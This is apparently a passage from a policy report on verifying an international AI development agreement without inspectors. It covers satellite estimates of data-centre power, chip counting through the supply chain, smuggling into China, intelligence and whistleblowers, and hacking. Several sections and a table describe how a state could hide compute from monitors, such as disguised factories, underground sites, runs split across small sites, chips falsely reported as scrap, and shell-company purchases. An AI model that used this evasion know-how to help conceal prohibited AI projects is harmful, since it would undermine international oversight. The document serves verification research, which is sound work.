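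This uncertainty would matter if a deal capped the size of each site. Horinger would probably comply with a cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents, but the range of estimates extends well above that limit. There would be little doubt that it complied with a cap of 500,000. Satellites are therefore more useful for enforcing a limit set far above the size of ordinary sites.

Even when a site is known, it may be unclear who owns the chips. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that a campus in Inner Mongolia has 221 MW of IT power and 123,000 H100-equivalents, but says only that the chips "possibly" belong to ByteDance.

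### How large a covert cluster would look

An H100 draws about 0.7 kW, or roughly 1.4 kW with its share of the server, network and cooling. At that rate, 100,000 H100s need about 140 MW and 10,000 need about 14 MW. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates about 150 MW for 100,000.

Other chips change the result considerably. The last two rows of this table use the figures for Colossus 2 and Horinger, with a fifth added for cooling and other overheads:

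| Chips | Power per H100-equivalent | Power for 10,000 | Power for 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.4 kW | 14 MW | 140 MW |
| Newer chips, as at Colossus 2 | 1.0 kW | 10 MW | 100 MW |
| Huawei chips, as at Horinger | 2.5 kW | 25 MW | 250 MW |

For now, a covert cluster in China would be easier to find than an American one of the same capacity, because China relies on less efficient Huawei chips. Monitors would lose this advantage if China had access to more efficient chips.

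A 140 MW site would be about a tenth the size of Colossus 2 but would still use as much electricity as roughly 140,000 American homes. Few buildings need that much, although some factories do, and an aluminium smelter can use several hundred megawatts. Bitcoin mines are even better cover because, like AI data centres, they run day and night and need heavy cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 such mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. A 14 MW site would draw no more power than many factories.

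Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 MW if nobody is trying to hide them. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could fit into about 2,000 square metres but would need cooling towers or large chiller plants, which are unusual on such a small building. A site with 1,000 could use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 would fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

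The 10 MW limit is based mainly on a classifier that Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres in satellite images. It identified every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below 10 MW, the largest of which was 3.2 MW. Four misses are too few to show where detection begins to fail, and an intelligence agency might do better.

False alarms are another problem. Suppose a classifier finds every large data centre but also flags 1% of other industrial buildings. In a country with 100,000 such buildings, it would produce 1,000 false alarms. If there were only one covert cluster, analysts would have to rule out all 1,000 to be sure of finding it.

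A given amount of compute also needs less power over time. Epoch AI found that the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months, and the record for power every ten. If both trends continued for 23 months, compute would grow almost tenfold and power about fivefold, so each unit of compute would need half as much power. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents that needs 10 MW today would then need only 5 MW, below Koopmanschap and Barten's limit.

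### Disguise, and what the chips are doing

All these estimates become less reliable if a state tries to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten write that monitors could not then rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger size would be difficult to hide. Teague and colleagues consider underground sites and ordinary-looking industrial buildings more likely hiding places than the seabed.

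A converted factory may be the most practical place to hide an AI data centre. It already has walls, a roof, a large power connection and a reason for lorries to visit, so monitors would miss most of the usual signs of construction. xAI built Colossus in a former appliance factory. The owner would still have to add cooling, but could put some of it indoors or disguise it as part of an industrial process.

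*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that governments already use geophysical sensors to detect underground construction and could use them to look for hidden data centres. An underground data centre would also need power and a way to release its heat, but a working mine or industrial plant nearby could explain the power use and the heat.

Power records might reveal a disguised data centre that images miss, because data centres use a large, steady amount of electricity. But a foreign government could not normally see those records without help from the local utility, and a site with its own generators might not appear in them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes satellite and infrared images as especially useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites.

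Even if monitors found every data centre and estimated its capacity correctly, images could not show what the chips were computing, because training a prohibited model takes much the same power and cooling as serving customers. Epoch AI often cannot tell who is using a data centre, because AI companies rent capacity under secret contracts. Monitors could therefore count large data centres, as they count missile silos, to verify a limit on the number of sites, but they could not verify a limit on what the owners train, especially if a state can split a prohibited run among several permitted sites.

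## Counting AI chips through the supply chain

Satellites cannot show which chips are inside a data centre. But a few companies make almost all advanced AI chips, so a state might count the chips as they leave the factory and then work out where they went.

Chips are harder to track than missile silos because they move. Monitors can photograph silos in the same places every month, but they have to follow chips through shippers, resellers and server builders, and may lose some on the way.

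### From the lithography machine to the server

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) points out that very few companies handle the early steps of the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Most AI chips use versions of a single TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants can run.

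An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies it with data quickly. Two or three companies dominate the HBM market. TSMC then mounts the processor and its memory on a single base, a step called packaging. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* identifies processors, memory and packaging as the three main bottlenecks in production, all in short supply since 2023. Finally, server builders install the chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron build most AI servers, typically with eight chips each.

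An outside state can learn something about every step, but rarely the number of chips:

| Step | What outsiders can learn unaided | What needs company records or access |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Roughly how many ASML sells | Where each machine is and how much it runs |
| Fabrication | How many plants there are, and where | Output for each customer, and the share of chips that work |
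| Memory | Suppliers' total sales | Deliveries to each chip designer |
| Packaging | Approximate capacity | The number of finished chips |
| Servers | The value of exports to each country | Chip models, serial numbers and final buyers |

Without the records, a state that knows how many wafers a plant processed can still only estimate how many working chips it made. A wafer is a disc of silicon on which a factory prints many chips, some of which don't work. If a plant processed 10,000 wafers with room for 60 chips on each, it made 420,000 working chips at a 70% success rate and 480,000 at 80%. Epoch AI has to use ranges for these success rates, and for inventories and manufacturing delays, based on analysts' reports and company disclosures.

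Trade statistics are the best public evidence at the other end of the chain. Taiwan reported exporting $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up 366% on a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. Any government could see that jump without spies or inspectors. But customs officials record the value of computers, not the number of AI chips. That sum would buy about 37,000 chips at $50,000 each, or about 47,000 at $40,000 each. The real number would be lower, because the total also includes ordinary computers and other server parts.

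### What the subtraction leaves

To find missing chips, monitors would use a simple formula:

chips unaccounted for = chips produced − chips in known sites − chips worn out

The result can be very wrong even when each number is nearly right. Suppose monitors estimate that factories have made 35 million chips, of which monitors have located 33 million and 1 million have worn out. That leaves 1 million unaccounted for. If factories had made 1% more chips than estimated, the true figure would be 1.35 million, which is 35% higher.

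The 35 million in this example is close to the world's actual stock, measured in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies a total of about 22 million at the end of 2025. According to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million in the last quarter of 2025. That was about 65.5% of shipments by the companies covered, so together they shipped about 4.5 million. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Epoch AI's Josh You, reports that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, companies would have sold another 13 million in the first half of 2026, bringing the total to about 35 million.

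One per cent of 35 million H100-equivalents is 350,000, enough for 35 covert clusters of 10,000 each, or for more than four data centres like Huawei's at Horinger. The number of physical chips is smaller, because most new chips are more powerful than an H100. Data centres held about 20 million AI chips, according to a July 2026 New York Times report quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, and one per cent of that is 200,000.

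Outsiders cannot currently get close to a 1% error. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* builds its estimates from company accounts, analysts' reports and news stories, and most of its 90% confidence intervals run from about two thirds to one and a half times the central figure. Errors for different chips partly cancel out in the world total, so the total is probably more accurate than the estimates for individual chips. But even a 5% error would be 1.75 million H100-equivalents.

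The number of chips in known sites is no more certain. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres covers a little under half of the world's AI compute, so monitors relying on it alone would be unable to account for about 19 million H100-equivalents. Few of these are likely to be hidden, but monitors could not identify a covert cluster among so many chips. Owners would first need to declare their chips, and monitors would then need a way to check the declarations.

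A state could also cheat by reporting working chips as scrap and moving them to a covert cluster. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of a chip at three to six years. Most of the world's chips are newer than that, so few have worn out yet, but the number will grow. If a state declared 3 million chips and reported that a fifth had failed, it could hide 60,000 if one in ten of those reports were false. The SALT negotiators faced a similar problem with old missile launchers and agreed on procedures for dismantling them in view of satellites, but satellite images can't show whether a chip has been destroyed.

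For a deal between the United States and China, the world total matters less than each country's share. Epoch AI has estimated these shares from customs records and domestic production data. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) explains that the customs method works because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. The same article gives China about 18% of the world's chips by number. China's average chip therefore has about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere, so monitors who counted chips without identifying the models would badly overestimate China's compute.

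### Why Scher and Thiergart would track chips

Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that tracking chips is more reliable than searching for secret data centres. They doubt that monitors could find every site that mattered, because a state could split a training run among many small ones. A run on 100,000 H100s could be split among twenty clusters of 5,000, each drawing only about 6 MW. About 500 data centres worldwide already had more than 10 MW. Even if splitting the run raised its cost by 30%, a government determined to cheat could afford it.

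Scher and Thiergart point out that most data centres have nothing to do with AI, citing a 2024 estimate that other kinds of computing used more than 80% of data centre electricity. If a treaty covered every data centre above 5 MW, inspectors would spend much of their time in buildings without AI chips, including some that run classified government networks. Inspectors would have to look for AI chips in any case, so Scher and Thiergart think it may be simpler to track the chips starting at the factories that make them, of which there are fewer than 20.

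This is a good argument for counting chips, but not for a deal without inspectors. Scher and Thiergart think states could immediately introduce a version in which owners register their chips, inspectors count a random sample, and cameras monitor for any that leave. They expected the alternative, chips that can prove their own location, to take at least two years to develop. They warn that lost or stolen chips would be hard to find because they look like other computer hardware from a distance. A state that monitored only from outside would have this problem with every chip it had not tracked from the factory.

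Scher and Thiergart think searching for data centres might work if only sites with more than 50,000 AI chips mattered. They also want intelligence agencies to look for undeclared sites while inspectors track the chips.

### A guess at how many would escape

Even strict controls would miss some chips. A member of MIRI's technical governance team, defending the institute's proposed agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, expected monitors to find the vast majority of existing chips and nearly all new ones. The team member said nobody knows how many would be missed, but guessed between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents.

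This is one person's estimate, made without a calculation, and the top of the range is 50 times the bottom. The range is 0.03% to 1.4% of a stock of 35 million chips. The upper end is close to the 1.5% of chips that the AI Futures Project's "Plan A" would leave untracked.

The guess also assumes much more access than a deal without inspectors would provide. MIRI's agreement includes audits of suppliers, inspections of data centres and video cameras in chip factories. Without these measures, more chips would presumably be missing, though nobody has published a comparable estimate for outside observation alone.

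The same writer expected the number of unmonitored chips to fall over time as they broke down. If chips last three to six years, a hidden stock of 500,000 chips of mixed ages would lose roughly 80,000 to 170,000 a year. But the stock would shrink only if the state could not replace its losses with smuggled or secretly made chips.

### Smuggling despite export controls

American export controls provide the best real-world test of whether governments can keep track of chips. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers nevertheless brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock at the time and a third of China's.

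Epoch AI combined two estimates of how many AI chips were smuggled into China. The first started with indictments and news investigations, which allege that smugglers diverted nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch reduced this figure to account for possible errors and for chips that never reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. The second estimate multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by how much each one sold.

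The main uncertainty in the first estimate is the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI put at 10% to 80%. If investigators have confirmed 130,000 smuggled chips, the total would be 1.3 million at a 10% detection rate, 520,000 at 25%, and about 160,000 at 80%.

This leaves a wide range for China's total compute. Epoch AI estimates that China had acquired roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories by the end of 2025. Adding the smuggled chips brings the total to between 1.5 million and 2.8 million. If a deal had capped China at 2 million, American analysts relying on this evidence could not have told whether China was complying.

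The Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia catalogued equipment with only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. This gap does not show that the chips went to China, and it could be calculated only because Nvidia had access to the sites. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* cites reports that the US Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed and for months delayed placing it on a trade blacklist. The department listed the company on November 23, 2026.

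Public records can reveal smuggling too. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI compared the two countries' records of their trade with each other. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. This method depends on China continuing to publish honest figures. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, also found diverted chips in six months of government records, and concluded that its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume.

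Tracing shipments also requires help from the countries they pass through. Fortune (2025) reported that the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips that arrived there. As with the listening posts in Iran, the United States would lose this source if Malaysia's government stopped cooperating.

Export controls are an imperfect model for a restraint deal. China never agreed to them, and selling restricted chips is legal there, so the Chinese government had no reason to help enforce them. Under a deal, it would have promised to declare its chips and would risk a penalty if caught hiding some. On the other hand, many smugglers were easy to find because they needed customers. Reporters found more than 70 distributors advertising restricted chips online. A government that bought chips for a secret project would not need to advertise.

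### Chips sold before a deal

Once an agreement began, monitors could track new chips from the factory, but they would have to find the existing ones. According to Scher and Thiergart, companies had already sold millions of AI chips with no central record of where they went, and a state that expected an agreement could hide some of its stock before signing.

The stock of AI chips to count is growing quickly. By the estimate above, more than a third of the world's AI compute in mid-2026 had been sold in the previous six months. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped about 800,000 of the chips it makes for Google, equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. If 1% of those chips went missing, they would be enough for two clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents each.

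Governments could reduce the problem by starting to keep records before they agree on any limits. Scher and Thiergart recommend that governments track chip resales and require large cloud companies to report where their AI data centres are. Each state could do this at home without waiting for the other.

### China's own chips

Chips that China makes for itself are harder for outsiders to count. They don't pass through TSMC's current production lines or cross a border, so they don't appear in other countries' customs records. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the available figures for Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds, partly because China discloses little about its computing infrastructure.

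China's production of AI chips is still small by world standards. Huawei shipped about 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, by Voronoi's figures, or about 3% of the world total. But Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI compute in China, at least by the chips' rated performance, after official Nvidia exports paused.

If the Huawei figure is as uncertain as most of Epoch AI's estimates, the true number for that quarter could be anywhere from 88,000 to 198,000 H100-equivalents. That range of 110,000 is larger than the estimated capacity of Huawei's operating buildings at Horinger, and the uncertainty could accumulate every quarter.

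Forecasts vary even more. Rhodium Group modelled what would happen if the United States enforced strict controls on chips and on renting them remotely. By 2030, the United States would have 17 times as much compute as Chinese firms if China's chip production grew slowly, but only five times as much if it grew quickly. If the United States signed a deal assuming slow growth, China could turn out to have more than three times as much compute as expected, even without smuggling.

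China would probably find it easier to count American chips than the United States would to count Chinese ones. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and all five publish accounts for their investors. Those accounts report spending rather than chip counts, so China could still miss a covert American cluster. The United States would have to estimate the output of Chinese factories from much less published information, so it would have more reason to ask for inspectors.

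## What spies, intercepts and insiders add

Satellites cannot show what a data centre's chips are doing, and trade records cannot account for every chip. The argument's fourth premise was that other intelligence covers much of what these sources miss. This intelligence includes agents and defectors, intercepted messages, hacked computers, and records of money, goods and jobs. For example, a photograph can show that a factory has unusually large cooling equipment, but an engineer there can explain what it cools.

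### Methods that need little access

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Akash Wasil and co-authors list five methods that a state could use without its rival's permission:

| Method | What it could show about a hidden AI project | How the project could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Remote sensing | Buildings, cooling equipment and heat | Build underground, or release heat into a large body of water |
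| Whistleblowers | The project's location, purpose and staff | Keep the project small and cut staff off from outsiders |
| Energy monitoring | Heavy power use at an undeclared site | Disguise the power use, or build inside a power plant |
| Customs data | Imports of chips or parts beyond what declared sites need | Use older chips or make them at home |
| Financial intelligence | Large purchases of chips and other equipment | Buy through shell companies |

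Some of these methods need more cooperation than the list suggests. A foreign state would probably have to steal another country's power records. Wasil and colleagues cite a precedent for financial intelligence, in which a bank's report to the US authorities exposed an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million. But that bank reported to its own government. A Chinese state bank would not tell Washington about a secret Chinese project, so financial intelligence would work best when the project bought things abroad.

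Intercepted messages and hacked files could support any of these methods. If customs records showed that a furniture company had imported network switches, an intercepted email might reveal who wanted them.

Agencies could also watch the experts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI, chip design or chip manufacturing. If a dozen of them left their jobs in the same month and stopped publishing, an agency would want to know where they had gone. According to Smithson, in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, the former Soviet bioweapons scientist Serguei Popov took the few "lousy, lousy papers" his old colleagues later published as a sign that the old secrecy was back. Silence is a weaker clue in AI because companies already keep many of their methods secret.

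Aaron Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 ways to check limits on AI research and concludes that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the best ways to find covert projects. Scher also thinks AI research is harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes. About half of the algorithmic innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were developed with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. No known method could find every cluster of that size, so monitors would have to find the people doing the research.

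### How evidence combines

Suppose an agency has a list of 1,000 suspicious sites, and 5% of them, or 50, are real violations. An informant network flags 80% of the real violations and 10% of the innocent sites. It therefore flags 40 real violations and 95 innocent sites, so the chance that a flagged site is a violation is

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.30

If a second, independent source, such as intercepted messages, has the same error rates, it also flags 80% of the 40 real violations (32) and 10% of the 95 innocent sites (about 10). The chance that a site is a violation rises to about 77% when both sources flag it.

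But two sources may make the same mistake. An unexplained power load and an unusual amount of heat could both come from a bitcoin mine. If the second source wrongly flags half of the innocent sites that the first source flagged, instead of a tenth, a site flagged by both has only a 40% chance of violating the agreement. If the second source just repeats the first, the chance stays at 30%.

| Rule for flagging a site | Real violations flagged, of 50 | Innocent sites flagged, of 950 | Chance that a flagged site is a violation |
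|---|---|---|---|
| One source flags it | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Two independent sources both flag it | 32 | about 10 | 77% |
| Two sources that share mistakes both flag it | 32 | about 48 | 40% |
| Either of two independent sources flags it | 48 | about 181 | 21% |

The agency also has to choose between missing violations and raising false alarms. If it waits for both sources to flag a site, it misses 18 of the 50 violations. If it acts on either, it misses only two but suspects 181 innocent sites. How reliable a flag is also depends on how common violations are. If only 5 of the 1,000 sites were violations, a site flagged by two independent sources would still have only about a 24% chance of being one.

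Intelligence reports are often less independent than they look. Several can come from the same person, and analysts who have seen one report may let it influence how they read the next. In 2002 a US intelligence estimate stated with "high confidence" that Iraq's biological weapons programme was active, and described mobile production units. A presidential commission later found that the claim about mobile units came from a single defector, codenamed Curveball. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, found no credible evidence of the mobile units.

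### How many people can keep a secret

The best reason for optimism is that a large AI project needs many people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counted 287 contributors listed in the paper on OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. The lists probably leave out construction workers, maintenance staff and suppliers, who might also notice a violation.

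Suppose each person has a 1% chance of telling a foreign government about a secret project, independently of the others. In a project of 287 people, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99<sup>287</sup>, or about 94%. In a project of 20 people, it is 18%. The individual chance matters as much as the number of people. If it falls from 1% to 0.1%, the larger project's risk of exposure drops to 25%.

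Splitting the chips among many sites makes them harder for satellites to find but requires more people. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* considers a covert network of tens of thousands of small sites, each needing technicians to set it up and maintain it. No government could be sure that every technician would stay silent. A state could avoid this problem by putting a smaller cluster in one well-guarded building.

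Governments could encourage insiders to come forward. A US programme for reporting securities fraud gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties collected, and Scher notes that it has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests offering asylum to informants and their families. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), adds that people working on a secret project might be afraid of what they were building. But it warns that other countries might see rewards as "paying citizens to defect". Rewards could also attract people who make false claims.

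A state that expects informants can choose its staff carefully, watch them and threaten them. In 1991 Iraq made its bioweapons scientists sign a document saying they would be executed if they revealed the programme's progress. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* acknowledges that a small, carefully vetted group might escape notice, and calls the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes "unclear". It recommends regular meetings between inspectors and employees, which would make it harder to silence people but would require the host state's consent.

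Automation will probably reduce the number of people who need to know about a secret AI project. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. An AI system is easy to copy and has no family abroad or bank account to watch. People would still have to build the data centre and run the organisation, but few of them would need to know what the chips were for. Developers could train AI systems that do research to report violations. A government running a secret project would try to remove that training, but the people it asked to do so would learn about the violation.

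### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972, banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Britain had proposed on-site verification, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed it from the text, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. Soviet leaders approved a huge expansion of their programme just before the treaty was signed. It later employed about 65,000 people at 40 to 50 facilities, by Smithson's count.

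If each of those people had had even a 0.1% chance of going to a Western government, about 65 would have done so. But no high-ranking insider escaped to the West until 1989. This calculation fails partly because most of the staff did not know enough to expose the programme. Scientists passed through up to four levels of security clearance. Officials told them at the second level that their work was purely defensive, and they learned only at the third that it was for attack. The KGB watched them constantly, and only a handful of the most trusted could travel abroad. Many objected to the work but feared what would happen if they quit. These fears affected everyone at once, so each person's chance of leaking was not independent of the others'.

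Much of the programme also had a civilian cover. An organisation called Biopreparat ran nearly 40 facilities, many of which also made medicines or veterinary products. Photographs of one enormous factory, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, showed bunkers but revealed little about what the buildings contained. American analysts studying a test site on an island in the Aral Sea saw military buildings and possible test grids. In a 1965 report they declined to call it a biological weapons site, partly because it did not resemble the American and Soviet proving grounds they knew.

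Western agencies had some evidence of the programme. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people downwind. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. By March 1980 the US Defense Intelligence Agency had accounts from four Soviet sources, including a doctor who had learned that the patients' symptoms did not fit that explanation. During the 1980s analysts who studied Soviet scientific papers agreed that Moscow was trying to engineer new biological agents, and US reports identified at least seven military facilities. But Doug MacEachin, the CIA's head of arms control, thought these assessments went beyond the evidence and lacked credibility.

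Christopher Davis, who studied the Soviet biological weapons programme for British defence intelligence, said in a Frontline interview (*Dr. Christopher Davis*) that Britain knew "quite a lot of the bones" but lacked detail, especially about the weapons. Then, in October 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. He revealed that the programme was much larger than Western agencies had realised and that part of it was strategic, meaning that it could decide the outcome of a war.

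Even good sources knew only part of the Soviet bioweapons programme. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, points out that Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about the highest-level decisions. Officials also sometimes failed to believe good sources. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, defected in 1992 and told the Americans about pathogens engineered to resist medicines. One of the scientists debriefing him called this "sheer fantasy". Officials began to believe him only after a veteran of the old American bioweapons programme joined the interviews. Intelligence agencies will similarly need people who know AI to understand informants from AI projects.

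Meanwhile, the Soviets were convinced that the Americans were cheating too, because they would have done so in America's place, according to *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Wellerstein's (2012) notes on a talk by Leitenberg. The FBI and the US Army had used a double agent to spread false claims that America was continuing a secret programme, and stopped only in 1971. Soviet intelligence never found where this work was supposed to be happening. Leitenberg found no evidence of whether the false claims influenced Soviet policy, but the episode shows that failing to find a secret programme may not reassure a government that expects one.

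The Soviet case is discouraging for a deal without inspectors, because the treaty had been in force for more than 14 years when Pasechnik defected. A large covert AI project might be easier to find, since a data centre with 100,000 H100s leaves more outside traces than a biological laboratory. But a small cluster would be about as hard to spot as a laboratory, and an AI deal would be unlikely to survive even a few years' delay in detecting a violation.

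### Evidence too secret to show

Britain quietly shared Pasechnik's information with Washington. But *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) reports that President George H. W. Bush did not mention it when he met Mikhail Gorbachev in Malta that December. On May 14, 1990, the American and British ambassadors in Moscow protested privately. Three days later, the US secretary of state, James Baker, handed his Soviet counterpart a paper on the subject. Soviet documents show that officials had already decided to keep up the story about contaminated meat. Leitenberg counts as many as 15 approaches by American and British leaders and diplomats by July 1991, none of which persuaded Moscow to close the programme.

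Moscow already knew that Pasechnik had left, but when an informant still works inside a project, using their information can expose them. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026) describes this problem for audits of AI companies, where an employer might work out who had complained from the timing or target of an investigation. Governments would have the same difficulty. If only ten engineers knew about a hidden cluster and Washington asked Beijing about the building that housed it, Chinese security officers would have ten suspects. To protect the informant, Washington could wait or ask about several other buildings at the same time, but waiting would use up warning time.

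Allies and legislators would have to decide whether to trust evidence they could not examine. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations about Iraq's supposed mobile laboratories. His audience could not question the source, Curveball, and publicizing the claim did not make it more reliable. Members of Congress might remember this if a president, relying on an unnamed source, accused China of hiding chips. They might also suspect that a president who wanted to preserve a deal was keeping quiet about a violation.

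MIRI's draft treaty would create an international technical body but have it rely mainly on intelligence from member states. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that countries with weak intelligence services could count on the United States and China to police each other, because each would be acting in its own interest. That is a good reason to expect both to look hard for violations, but a weaker reason to believe their accusations, since either might want an excuse to leave the deal. Inspectors could give other countries a way to check those accusations.

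### Hacking as verification

Hacking could fill the largest gap in outside observation, which is what a laboratory's chips are doing. An intruder in the laboratory's network might learn this from training records and internal messages. But the same access might let the intruder steal a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) or plant code to disable the data centre later. Perrigo, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, describes two cases from a study by the consultancy Gladstone AI. An attacker stole intellectual property from an American company's AI data centre, and an attack on a single component could have shut down a similar site for months.

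The 1972 bans on interference and concealment protected satellites, which photograph a silo from orbit without altering it. If an AI deal gave hacking the same protection, a company that fixed a security flaw might be interfering with verification, and one that encrypted its files might be concealing evidence. To comply, companies would have to leave openings that thieves could also use. No government is likely to accept that for its most valuable models.

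Lawfare reports that states have historically resisted stronger legal protection against foreign intrusion, but have more reason to want it now that they treat model weights as national security assets. An AI deal that banned hacking would remove a useful source of information, and each side would probably suspect the other of continuing anyway. A deal would most likely not mention hacking, as happened with U-2 spy planes in 1972. Each side would keep hacking at its own risk, and the other would be free to expel intruders. But when a company found an intruder, its government would have to guess whether the rival was checking compliance, stealing a model or preparing an attack.

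A narrower arrangement might work better. The two states could agree on a set of records to open to each other and treat any other intrusion as hostile. But this would be a cooperative measure, and it would not reveal projects missing from the records.

### Who sees whom better

China can probably see more of American AI development than the United States can see of China's. American companies announce many of their data centres, and their employees sign open letters and talk to reporters. An American who discovered a secret violation could go to Congress or a newspaper without contacting Beijing, and Chinese analysts could read the story. A Chinese engineer has no comparable way to make such a discovery public, and would take a much greater risk by contacting Washington.

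American laboratories may also be easier to hack than Chinese ones. Researchers told Gladstone AI that security at leading laboratories had improved but could not withstand an attack by a state. OpenAI replied that claims about its own security appeared outdated. Nobody has published a similar study of Chinese laboratories, and American agencies may have secret access to them.

Data centres in other countries give both sides opportunities to spy. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) explains that American and Chinese companies sometimes rent space in the same building, where a tenant or technician could plant a device or replace a part. Shared buildings hold about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. But a government would be unlikely to put a covert cluster next to its rival's computers, so such access is more useful for stealing models than for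 catching violations.

American companies and officials have good reasons to improve security against Chinese theft. If they succeed, China will also lose some of its ability to check what American laboratories are doing, and may then want inspectors as much as the United States does.

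## Which AI limits could be checked from outside

SALT I limited missile launchers, which satellites could count, but left out multiple warheads because satellites could not count them. An AI deal without inspectors would also need limits that outsiders can check. These would be harder to find because the parties want to restrain what AI systems can do, and the things outsiders see best, such as buildings and cooling equipment, are only loosely related to that.

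The table lists seven possible rules, starting with the easiest to check from outside.

| Rule | What a violation would look like | What outsiders would miss | Could outside observation be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on data-centre size or power | A site with too much cooling or too large a power supply | Better chips in the same building | Yes, for large violations |
| Freeze on new sites | Construction of a new data centre | Converted factories and small sites | Yes, for large sites |
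| Cap on chip production | A new chip plant | Extra output from an existing plant | Only if the cap is on plants |
| Ceiling on training compute | At most, an undeclared data centre | Prohibited runs at permitted sites | Only if every permitted site is small |
| Limit on further training of existing models | Nothing distinctive | Almost everything | No |
| Ban on AI systems doing AI research | Perhaps a sudden improvement in released models | Almost everything | No |
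| Limits on use | Sometimes the resulting harm | Secret use and preparation | No |

### Data centres

A cap on the size of each data centre is the nearest AI equivalent to the 1972 limit on launchers. It would be easier to check in megawatts than in H100-equivalents, because satellite images do not show which chips a site contains. If power estimates were as accurate as Epoch AI's have been at sites with known figures, monitors could be confident that a 600 MW site broke a 300 MW cap. They would often be unsure about a 330 MW site, but an extra 10% might not matter much.

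A fixed power cap would allow more computing over time, because owners could replace old chips with more efficient ones. The Soviets did something similar when they put the larger SS-19 missile into permitted silos. To prevent this, the parties could agree in advance to lower the cap every year.

Agreements that limit the size of each data centre would also need to limit each country's total computing power. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Robi Rahman of MIRI (2026) cites a study by Sevilla and Troynikov of how 23 large data centres, linked by 4,800 km of fibre-optic cable, could train a single model. If a deal allowed a country 20 sites of 100,000 H100-equivalents each, the country might be able to use all two million together. Monitors could add up the sites they had found, but would have trouble counting computing power that the country rented abroad.

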